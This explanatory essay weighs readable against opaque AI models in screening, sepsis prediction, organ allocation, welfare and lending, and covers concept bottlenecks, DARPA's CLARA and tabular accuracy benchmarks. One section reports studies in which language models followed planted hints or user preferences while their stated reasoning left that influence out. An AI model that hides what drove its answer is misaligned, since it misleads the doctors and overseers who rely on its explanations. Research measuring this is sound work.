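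The result for interval cancers is weaker than some reports suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, which it narrowly did.

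It is unclear how many of the extra cancers found with AI were worth finding early. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group as about 53,000 women. With the rates in the table, this implies that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93 appeared later. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 80, but they fell by only about 11. Some of the others may be slow-growing cancers that it helps to find early, and some might never have harmed anyone. The trial did not follow women for long enough to tell these apart, or to show whether fewer women died with AI-supported screening.

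At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial tested the network and radiologists working together. It showed that a screening service can use an opaque model to choose which images need a second reader, and catch more cancers without more false alarms. No group of women had their images sorted by a readable model, so the trial didn't test whether the model needed to be opaque.

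The trial's conditions were also fairly favourable. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that it took place in one country and used one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers had no data on the women's ethnicity.

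### When good results do not travel

The most serious objection to relying on tests is that a good result in one hospital may be weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's accuracy depends on the patients, the equipment and how staff keep records.

The usual example is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The program raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients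 with sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The change of hospital was one cause of the tool's lower accuracy, and Epic's definition of sepsis was another. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The program therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the moment they recognised it. The Michigan team excluded alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in, since these came too late to help.

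This history supports both sides of the argument. Outsiders exposed the fault by testing, without an explanation of any individual score. But antibiotic orders were among the program's inputs, and a doctor who saw them on a list could have suspected the problem before hundreds of hospitals had installed the program. As with COMPAS, secrecy was more of an obstacle than complexity, since the model was a logistic regression.

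Supporters of testing reply that each hospital should test a model on its own patients and keep checking it afterwards. The second version of Epic's sepsis model lends this some support. It is more complex than the first, combining many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had each adjusted it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site.

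The same study shows why one national test would not be enough. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Even with the right setting, between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The evaluation also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because the program cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count.

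Monitoring gets harder once staff start using a model. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Researchers then use those orders to decide who had sepsis, so a false alert can look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

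Some systems do perform well at new sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a mammography system on about 116,000 cases from five screening services, and its performance held up in all of them. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, although it would also have recalled more women for further tests. A buyer cannot know in advance whether a system will perform well at its site, and hospitals commonly install sepsis tools without testing them locally.

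### Justifying the choices around a model

A test compares a model's outputs with a chosen target, so it can't show whether that target was a good choice. Reading the model may not show this either. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish models people cannot follow from models they can follow but cannot make sense of. A lender might publish a short, clear rule that nobody can connect to loan repayment. People then judge the rule by intuition, which is good at spotting absurd rules but poor at judging unfamiliar ones, and machine learning is useful in large part because it finds unfamiliar patterns.

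Selbst and Barocas would ask why the rules are what they are, and look for the answer in records of how people built the model and how they use it. In their credit example, one lender trains a model to minimise defaults and another to maximise profit. One automatically refuses anyone with more than a 50% predicted risk of default, while a credit union sends everybody between 40% and 60% to a loan officer. A third lender uses an accurate forecast to find people with few alternatives and charge them extra, a practice people can object to without seeing inside the model.

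The records could be an impact statement, which an organisation publishes before it uses a system, as American agencies do for projects that affect the environment. Or the organisation could keep them private until a lawsuit or audit requires their disclosure. The benefits office would record why it adds 30 extra points for the combination of two employers and a late income report, who set the threshold at 50, and what alternatives it rejected.

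Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a technical aid to auditing in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). Before making any decisions, an office could file a cryptographic commitment to its rule, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It could later prove that it had applied the same rule to everybody, without publishing the rule. This would guard against favouritism and tampering, but not against a bad rule applied consistently.

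One weakness of documentation is that the organisation writes it itself. A company can produce a tidy account of its reasons after the fact, much as a model can come with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it calculated its output. The records are most useful when an outsider can compare them with what happened to the people affected.

### A liver score that stops counting at five years

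The UK's system for allocating donated livers shows that a formula can be public and still have the wrong target. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the scheme, which began in 2018 and offers most livers according to a calculated benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) defines that benefit as a patient's estimated survival over five years with the transplant, minus their estimated survival over the same period on the waiting list.

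Nothing in this definition is hard to follow, but it ignores every year of life after the fifth. Take two invented patients:

| | Aged 35 | Aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Years gained | 27 | 11 |
| Years the score counts | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The older patient comes first, although the younger one would gain more than twice as many years. Researchers found a similar pattern when they modelled scores from patient records at Edinburgh's transplant unit. Patients aged 60 or over had a median score of 1,317 days, and those aged 25 to 49 had 706, although the two groups were equally ill by standard measures. Predicted survival after a transplant was about 1,600 days for both groups, close to the five-year maximum of 1,826. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues write in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching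 algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seem unable to get a liver however ill they are.

The scheme reduced deaths among waiting patients in the short term, which is a real achievement. But it aimed to maximise the years of life gained from transplants, and a target that stops at five years is indefensible by that standard. Neither more accurate predictions of five-year survival nor a simpler formula would fix this problem.

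Choosing a better target is partly a moral question. According to Stanford HAI, the organisation that allocates kidneys in the United States held several public debates when it began rewriting its rules in 2003. A 2008 proposal would have maximised years of life by favouring younger patients across the board, which drew the opposite complaint about age. No trial could have settled how to balance total years of life against an older patient's claim to a fair chance.

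### Decisions with no result to test against

Mammography suits testing because biopsies and follow-up eventually show, for most women, whether the radiologist was right. Many decisions in courts and welfare offices have no such result. A court can check whether a defendant was arrested again, but no later event will show whether six years was the right sentence for Eric Loomis. Nor will one show how much hardship should entitle a family to help, or who should get the next liver. An institution can test the forecasts used in these decisions, but it has to justify the rest of each decision with reasons.

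Other decisions have a right answer that the institution sees only some of the time. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The benefits office finds out whether a claim was wrong only if it investigates, and it investigates only claims that score 50 or more. It could also investigate a random sample of claims below 50 to estimate how many wrong ones the network misses. The office would still have to decide how many honest claimants it is willing to investigate for each wrong claim it finds.

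## The case for building readable parts into neural networks

Rule lists and points scores need inputs that already mean something, such as a person's age or number of prior offences. Scans and letters don't come with such inputs, but neural networks are good at extracting them. Some researchers would therefore combine the two approaches, using a network to interpret the image or text and adding a readable step between that interpretation and the decision.

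### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then makes its decision from those alone. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020 and tested the design on knee X-rays, among other things. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, summarise it as

x → c → y

where x is the image, c the list of concepts and y the decision. Training reduces two errors at once, one for wrong concepts and one for wrong decisions. Somebody therefore has to label the concepts in the training images as well as the right decision. The step from concepts to decision is often a weighted sum.

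Take an invented model that grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 and recommends a specialist at 2 or above. Its concepts are three signs that radiologists can rate from 0 to 3: narrowing of the gap between the bones, bone spurs, and hardened bone beneath the joint surface. Its last step is

grade = 0.1 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.4 × spurs + 0.2 × hardening

For one patient the network rates narrowing at 2 and the other signs at 1, so the grade is 0.1 + 1.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.1, and the model recommends a specialist. The clinician notices that the patient's knee was bent, which can make the gap look narrower than it is. A second, properly positioned X-ray shows a normal gap. The clinician changes the narrowing rating to 0, a correction that an ordinary network has no way to accept. The grade falls to 0.7, and the model no longer recommends a specialist.

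The clinician still can't see why the network rated narrowing at 2, because the step from image to concepts is as opaque as before. But they can check the rating against the X-ray, which is much easier than checking a million weights.

This works only if each concept rating measures what its name suggests and nothing else. Ratings are usually decimals, and if the model learns both steps together, any information that improves the final grade can end up in them. Suppose older patients in the training data have higher grades than the three signs alone would predict, and the network can estimate age from the bones. It might rate narrowing at 2.3 for an older patient and 2.0 for a younger one with the same gap. The extra 0.3 adds 0.21 to the final grade after weighting, and a radiologist who reads "narrowing 2.3" can't tell that part of the rating reflects age.

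Researchers call this concept leakage. It also makes corrections less reliable, because a clinician who changes 2.3 to 2 removes the hidden information about age and may make the grade less accurate. Developers can reduce leakage by rounding the ratings to whole numbers or by training the concept step separately, but the model then loses accuracy if the named signs leave out something the decision needs. A later design, which Madsen and colleagues build on, adds a separate channel for unnamed information and penalises overlap between that channel and the concepts. People can't read this channel, but they can see how much it contributes.

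### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, came from Rudin's group in 2019. A version for breast lumps would work like this:

1. The network divides the mammogram into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.
2. It measures how close each patch is to each stored example, or prototype, and keeps the best match for each prototype.
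3. It multiplies each match by a weight and adds up the results for "malignant" and "benign".

If the best match with a spiky-edged malignant lump scores 3.0 and that prototype has a weight of 1.2, the match adds 3.6 points to "malignant". The doctor sees the two patches side by side, along with the points. A prototype network uses these comparisons to make its diagnosis, whereas the Rutgers and GE Healthcare system showed radiologists similar images only to explain a diagnosis that a network had already made.

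Doctors can misunderstand why the network matches two image patches. The network compares lists of numbers, which may be close because of contrast or image compression, while the doctor assumes that the spiky edge made the match. A doctor can usefully reject a prototype that shows a mark left by the scanner, but can't tell from a sensible-looking pair why the network matched the two patches.

### Networks joined to rules

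Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with logical rules. A standard exercise is to add two handwritten digits. A network assigns probabilities to the possible values of each digit, and a written rule does the addition. Suppose the network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being 3 and a 10% chance of being 8, and the second an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 6. Under the rule, the probability that the sum is 8 is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, and the probability that it is 9 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%.

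If the correct sum is 9, training works backwards through the rule and raises the probability that the second digit is 6. Nobody has to label the individual digits. DeepProbLog, a system from KU Leuven in Belgium, learns this way. *DeepLog* (Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues, 2026) presents newer software that turns several such rule languages into components for ordinary neural networks, so programmers can use logic without building a special system each time.

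However, learning only from final answers is risky. For example, a rule might refer a patient if an X-ray shows a fracture or a tumour, while the training data record only who needed a referral. The network could then label every fracture a tumour and still get every referral right, but the doctor would read the wrong reason. Labelling the findings in the training data would prevent this, but it takes specialists' time.

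Penn State's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes how a neural network and readable rules might be combined. The network looks for defects in pictures of welds. If it finds porosity (small gas pockets), a graph of welding rules links the defect to likely causes, such as moving the electrode too fast, and the system suggests a setting for the welder to check. Engineers can add rules as they learn them. The team is still building the system, so nobody knows yet how well it works. Its rules will explain what probably caused the porosity, but not why the network found porosity in the picture.

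### CLARA and the return to rules

DARPA made the clearest public return to rules in February 2026, when it opened a programme called CLARA. Benjamin Grosof, its manager, set out the reasoning for prospective applicants in a table. "Automated reasoning" in it means software that draws conclusions by logic, including from if-then rules. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, listed these strengths and weaknesses:

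| | Machine learning | Automated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | Broad use; good at dialogue in ordinary language | High assurance; verifiable; strong explanations |
| Weaknesses | Weak assurance; weak explanations; prone to error | Narrow use; can be too slow when the logic is rich |

Like Gunning's chart ten years earlier, the table contains no measurements. Grosof's main example of what rules can do was a 2015 pilot he had worked on, which checked compliance with a US banking regulation. It gave a proof with every answer and had a false alarm rate about 100 times lower than the mostly manual process it was compared with. Banking regulations already exist as written rules, so checking compliance with them is close to the best case for automated reasoning.

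According to DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), the call for proposals defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans, based on automated logical proofs" and vetted building blocks. Software must be able to check each output by proof, and a person should be able to expand any step of the explanation into at most ten smaller steps. The systems must also make no more errors than the best existing ones, whereas DARPA's 2016 call invited readable models even if they performed worse.

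CLARA has two technical areas. In the first, teams develop methods that combine at least one kind of machine learning with at least one kind of automated reasoning. The second is for a software library that lets people fit those methods together. Possible uses range from choosing military targets to giving medical guidance.

DARPA wants CLARA systems to have logic inside the learned model, as the basis for its training and conclusions. DARPA's *CLARA* page criticises the common practice of attaching a reasoning tool to a language model, because the model can query the tool without using its answer.

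A proof shows only that a conclusion follows from its premises. One of Grosof's examples is a rule against firing on a target too close to a school bus. Even if the rule is sound, applying it depends on a network recognising the bus. When a prospective applicant asked how probable something must be before the system acts on it, DARPA replied that systems should report probabilities and the uncertainty in them, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

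Another applicant asked whether logical proofs would be enough to show strong explainability, or whether teams should plan studies with people. DARPA told the teams building the systems that they did not need to plan for the ethics approval such studies require. This is a step back from its earlier explainable-AI programme, which required explanations to be tested on users. A reader could follow a valid proof without seeing why its premises are right, as Clancey found with MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

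Each team can receive at most $2 million over two years, an amount some teams in the earlier programme could expect in a single year. An amendment from DARPA (2026) set target dates of 16 June for awards and 22 June for the start of work. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners by early December.

### A language model with named concepts

The first concept bottlenecks used a few dozen or a few hundred labels, but a language model needs many more because it has to handle almost any subject. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, tried to build a language model with a concept bottleneck. Their software tagged millions of documents, merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, and used those concepts to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text.

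The result is Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. It has a concept layer just before its output, where each active concept raises or lowers the score of every candidate word. These contributions and an unnamed remainder add up exactly to the score. For any passage the model generates, a user can see the prompt words, concepts and training texts it is attributed to. The user can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

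Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer slightly reduced predictive performance, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison can't separate the effect of readability from the effect of less training, so the experiments with and without the layer are better evidence that readability reduces performance only slightly.

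The exact sum covers only the last step, though. As in the knee model, an ordinary deep network computes how active each concept is, and part of each score doesn't come from any named concept. A hospital could learn that the concept "kidney disease" raised a drug's score but not what made that concept active. The model is also small by current standards, and its maker has an interest in the result.

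### Tracing what an ordinary model computes

Most organisations that use a language model will use one that was not designed to be readable. Other researchers study the activity inside such models to work out what they compute. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. It replaces parts of a model with a more readable approximation, in which each unit tends to respond to one recognisable thing. It then maps how those units led to a particular word in the model's output.

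In a medical example, the team described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check. The map showed active units for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the model had not named it. Its answer, problems with her vision, fits that diagnosis.

The team reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only part of the computation. Each map took a person hours to interpret, even though the prompts were short. The figure is well over a year old and newer tools may do better, but a doctor could not have relied on this method for any given patient.

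The same team traced how the model added 36 and 59. Some units estimated the sum while others worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

### Stated reasoning and MYCIN's trace

That description is stated reasoning, the steps a language model writes out before or with its answer. It looks like a successor to MYCIN's replies to WHY and is much easier to read. A doctor can follow it without special training and ask for more detail.

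MYCIN printed Rule 037 because it was applying that rule, and deleting the rule would have removed that step from its reasoning. A language model generates its reasons the way it generates all its text, by predicting what comes next. The written steps become part of the input for the answer, so they can influence it, and some problems may be too long to solve without them. But the answer doesn't have to follow from those steps, and something missing from them may have determined it.

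Researchers test for this by planting a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. Each model answered every question without a hint, and then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model then judged whether the reasoning had acknowledged relying on the hint. Overall it had in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. The share also depended on the hint:

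| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the method of judging. A second method, which looked for key words before using other language models as judges, gave 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor. The results probably differ because a model can mention the professor's opinion without presenting it as a reason for its answer. An earlier experiment, from 2025, found only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition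 of acknowledgement explain the difference. The rates vary, but in all these studies the models' reasoning often left out an influence.

The professor hint matters most for decision support, because a doctor may well mention a suspected diagnosis when asking for a second opinion. If the model agrees because of that remark but gives only medical reasons, the doctor will think it reached the same diagnosis independently.

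Readers who see only the final reply learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Hints in real work are rarely so obvious. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, before asking questions like whether a county should resettle refugees. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool that retrieved emails or notes. Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

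All 15 models stated it less often when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they received a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help. Decision-support software usually gets its facts from records, so these tests are closer to how a hospital or benefits office would use a model than tests that put a hint in the question.

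Adjusting a model's internal activity may make its stated reasoning more faithful. Nguyen and Cox (2026) tested this on three small models in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. The models used hints about as often as before, but mentioned more of the hints they used in their reasoning.

### Tests on medical questions

Another test removes a stated reason from the question to see whether the answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Deleting a single listed concept from the question changed the answer only 23.3% of the time.

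In one case, GPT-4o-mini diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited unusual physical features and a heart defect. The model gave the same diagnosis when the case description omitted the physical features (a small jaw and cleft palate), but a different one when the description omitted the heart defect. Bolla and colleagues concluded that the model had cited the physical features without using them.

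A low figure doesn't prove that, though. If five findings all point to one diagnosis, a good doctor should still reach it without one of them. This could also explain why deletions changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of right ones, which Bolla and colleagues took as a sign of shortcuts. In the newborn's case, they also counted "DiGeorge syndrome" as a concept the answer depended on. That was the model's own diagnosis, not a finding in the case as they print it, so it is unclear what they deleted.

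In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by checking the reasoning as well as the answer. They changed clinical details in exam questions, for example by reversing a finding or altering the patient's age, and tested 14 models, most of them small and older. After 72.9% of these changes, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the new detail. When they changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", one model still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

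Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found it still defensible for 98.5% of them. The reasoning was more worrying, because it often still described the patient in the original question. A doctor would have to read the record as well as the explanation to notice that "chronic" in the record had become "acute" in the explanation.

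In *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), Afolabi and colleagues removed steps from the reasoning. Only about 10% of the steps individually affected the answer, and removing steps improved predictions about as often as it harmed them. Reasoning can contain several steps that support the same conclusion, so this too is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, a doctor who finds a mistake in one step can't assume that correcting it would change the model's answer, whereas correcting a concept did change the answer for the knee.

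A language model can translate a question into a short program for a computer to run, so that an explicit rule produces the answer. Young notes that this works only where such a translation is possible. In the benefits office, a language model could read a claimant's letters and record whether the claimant had reported income late and had two employers. Ordinary software would then look up the score in the four-row table. The caseworker could be sure that the table had produced the score of 70, and would only have to check the two facts against the letters.

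## Whether readable models are less accurate

DARPA's chart showed explainability rising as accuracy fell, while Rudin reported that she had yet to find a high-stakes task that needed a complete black box. Both positions depend on a measurable gap, which is how much less accurate the best interpretable model for a given task is than the best model of any kind. Measuring it properly requires strong models on both sides. Comparing a carefully tuned neural network with plain logistic regression can exaggerate the gap, because a better readable model may exist, and comparing an additive model with an untuned opaque model can understate it.

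Whether readable models are less accurate also depends on the form of the data. Zapata Gonzalez argues that, unlike with images and ordinary language, there need not be a trade-off between readability and accuracy with tabular data, such as credit files, criminal records and most hospital records.

### Tables of meaningful columns

For years, boosted trees were the strongest opaque models for tabular data. They add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. An additive model matched them at predicting pneumonia deaths. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, June 2025) reported that boosted trees were still strong, but that well-tuned neural networks had caught up and pretrained networks did best on small tables.

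Pretrained tabular networks have since moved well ahead in accuracy. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one with about 29 million weights that learned entirely from artificial tables. A program drew random diagrams of causes and effects and generated a table from each. The network learned to predict some rows' outcomes from the other rows. A lender gives such a network past loans and their outcomes along with a new application, and gets a prediction without further training. The prediction is even harder to follow than an ordinary network's, because it depends on the past loans supplied as well as on the weights.

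TabArena is now a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets, which Erickson and colleagues chose by hand from 1,053. Cheng and colleagues print its standings for October 2026, when it had 99 entries, many of them the same model with different settings. These are the best entries for several kinds of model:

| Model | Can a person read it? | Elo, 38 classification tasks | Elo, 13 tasks predicting a number | Average gap to the best entry, all 51 |
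|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained network) | no | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 (pretrained network) | no | 1,929 | 2,269 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | no | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | no | 1,365 | 1,444 | 17.8% |
| Explainable boosting machine (additive) | yes | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | yes | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

As in chess, an Elo lead of 400 points means a model should win on ten datasets for every one it loses. Forecasts of default, reoffending and sepsis are classification tasks. On such tasks, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about two datasets in three, and Kumo-Tabular should beat the additive model on about 97 in 100. The additive model falls further behind boosted trees when it has to predict a number.

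A model can win often but by tiny margins, so the last column better shows how much accuracy an organisation would give up. It shows how much lower the best entry's error was than the model's, averaged across datasets. For yes-or-no tasks, the error is 1 minus the AUC, where the AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If every model were exactly its average distance from the best on some dataset, and the additive model had an AUC of 0.900, LightGBM would have 0.904 and Kumo-Tabular 0.917. Replacing the additive model with boosted trees would gain very little, while replacing it with a pretrained network would gain about four times as much.

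The table may understate how accurate readable models can be, because the leaderboard has no short rule lists, points scores or optimised decision trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at classification, so an organisation that tries only one may miss the best readable model for its task. The study tested no opaque models, so its results cannot show how much of the accuracy gap would close if organisations tried more readable methods.

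However, the table's entry for the additive model is a blend of several versions, which is harder to read than a single set of curves. The version with default settings has an overall rating of 1,192, compared with 1,254 for the blend.

TabArena also tests models on randomly chosen rows, so the test patients come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients. *Beyond IID* (2026) presents a second collection of 142 datasets. In some of these, the test cases are more recent than the training cases, or come from groups, such as hospitals, that the model has not seen. The three pretrained networks in that study led on small tables and random splits, but boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better on unseen groups and on the largest tables. By October, newer pretrained networks had the highest ratings across the whole collection. Neither set of results includes an additive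 model, so they don't show whether readable models lose more or less accuracy than opaque ones when used at a new hospital, where Epic's sepsis model did badly.

### From a gap in AUC to missed cases

A September 2026 study by Selbæk and Hammer found a gap of the same size using a different method. They trained four kinds of opaque model and built new predictors from explanations of them. For SHAP, they averaged each input's credits over cases with similar values of that input, which gave one curve per input. To predict a new case, they read each input's credit off its curve and added up the credits, without further fitting.

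| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained directly on the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP values | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Predictor built from LIME | 0.845 |

The study used 13 datasets, but AUC applies only to the eight classification tasks. Three of those are medical (breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease), and the others include spam and wine quality. None covers lending or reoffending. Selbæk and Hammer left out a well-known credit dataset because so many of its columns had only two values that it couldn't be used to tell the explanation methods apart.

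Selbæk and Hammer think their results count against Rudin's position. They argue that an organisation could keep the more accurate opaque model and learn almost as much from its explanations as from an additive model. But the SHAP-based predictor is itself additive, and the 0.022 it loses comes mainly from combinations of inputs that separate curves cannot show. A doctor who reads those curves therefore doesn't see the part of the calculation that makes the opaque model more accurate.

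The comparison may also understate how accurate each type of model can be. The figure for the opaque models is an average of four, so the best of them probably scored higher. The additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs, and adding them might have raised its score.

AUC does not translate directly into decisions, so this illustration uses invented conditions. The benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are wrong. The office sets each model's threshold so that it investigates one in ten honest claims. Each model's scores follow two equally wide bell curves, one for wrong claims and one for honest ones.

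| AUC | Wrong claims caught | Wrong claims missed | Honest claims investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.917 | 751 | 249 | 900 |
| 0.904 | 713 | 287 | 900 |
| 0.900 | 702 | 298 | 900 |

Under these assumptions, the office would miss 49 more wrong claims with the additive model than with the pretrained network, but only 11 more than with boosted trees. If 100 of the claims were wrong instead of 1,000, the differences would be about five and one. Such differences may be acceptable in a welfare office in exchange for a model that staff can check, but 49 missed cases would be much harder to accept in cancer screening.

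A model with a slightly higher AUC can still perform worse at a particular threshold. When Liyanage and Thayasivam tuned an additive model to detect card fraud, its average AUC rose from 0.9828 to 0.9832. But in the test data they report, the tuned model caught 93 of 123 frauds, down from 97, and raised 13 false alarms, up from 10.

### Why comparisons disagree

People who call the trade-off a myth can point to many ties between readable and opaque models, including the short rule list that predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce other comparisons from the documentation of the software package that contains the explainable boosting machine (EBM). The EBM had an AUC of 0.928 on an income dataset, where XGBoost had 0.927, and both had 0.981 on card fraud. On heart disease the EBM was well ahead, at 0.898 to 0.851.

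The heart disease result reflects XGBoost's settings or the small dataset more than readability, since plain logistic regression also beat XGBoost there, with 0.895. Tuning makes a large difference to these comparisons. With default settings, the October leaderboard has the explainable boosting machine at 1,192, LightGBM at 1,184 and XGBoost at 1,209, which is close to a three-way tie. TabArena's procedure then tries 200 other settings for each model and blends the best results. This raised LightGBM by 227 points and XGBoost by 150, but the explainable boosting machine by only 63, so a clear gap appears only with enough computing power for extensive tuning.

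A small lender without the staff for such tuning might reasonably have ignored the second result. Pretrained networks weaken the case for ignoring it because they ranked highest with default settings. The claim that readable models always match opaque ones on tabular data is therefore harder to defend than it was in 2025.

The claim that readable models are always less accurate often relies on a comparison with a weak readable model. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets using macro F1, a score that gives every category equal weight and reaches 1 for perfect predictions. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.974 and logistic regression only 0.358. But a single decision tree scored 0.932, so if that tree was short enough to read, most of the gap came from choosing a linear model rather than from requiring a readable one. On another dataset, XGBoost scored only slightly higher than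 logistic regression, 0.716 to 0.701.

Such differences usually depend on how much combinations of inputs affect the outcome. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy when combinations of many inputs dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Chance also matters, because a complex model can gain little accuracy over a simple one when the outcome is as unpredictable as reoffending.

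An analyst can sometimes remove the accuracy gap while preparing the data. In the benefits office, an additive model with one curve per input cannot reproduce the extra 30 points for claimants who both reported income late and have two employers. If the analyst adds a column that records whether both are true, the model can reproduce every score exactly, and the caseworker can still read it. TabArena does not add columns like this, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that doing so could change the ranking. The extra column would help an additive model most, since a tree or a network can learn the combination without it.

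Data cleaning can also affect the result. Billa and colleagues deleted columns with more than 30% of their values missing, and then every row that still had a gap. This is a sensible way to compare methods that cannot handle gaps, but in a hospital a missing test result may mean that no doctor thought the patient needed the test. A model that can use that information loses its advantage when rows with gaps are deleted. Billa and colleagues also left out artificial datasets, many of them generated from physics equations, because these could favour methods that search for equations.

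Pretraining might eventually help readable models too. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a pretrained network produces the curves of an additive model for a new table in a single pass. People could read and check the finished model, though not how the network arrived at the curves. GAMformer has no entry on the October leaderboard, so its accuracy relative to current opaque models is unclear.

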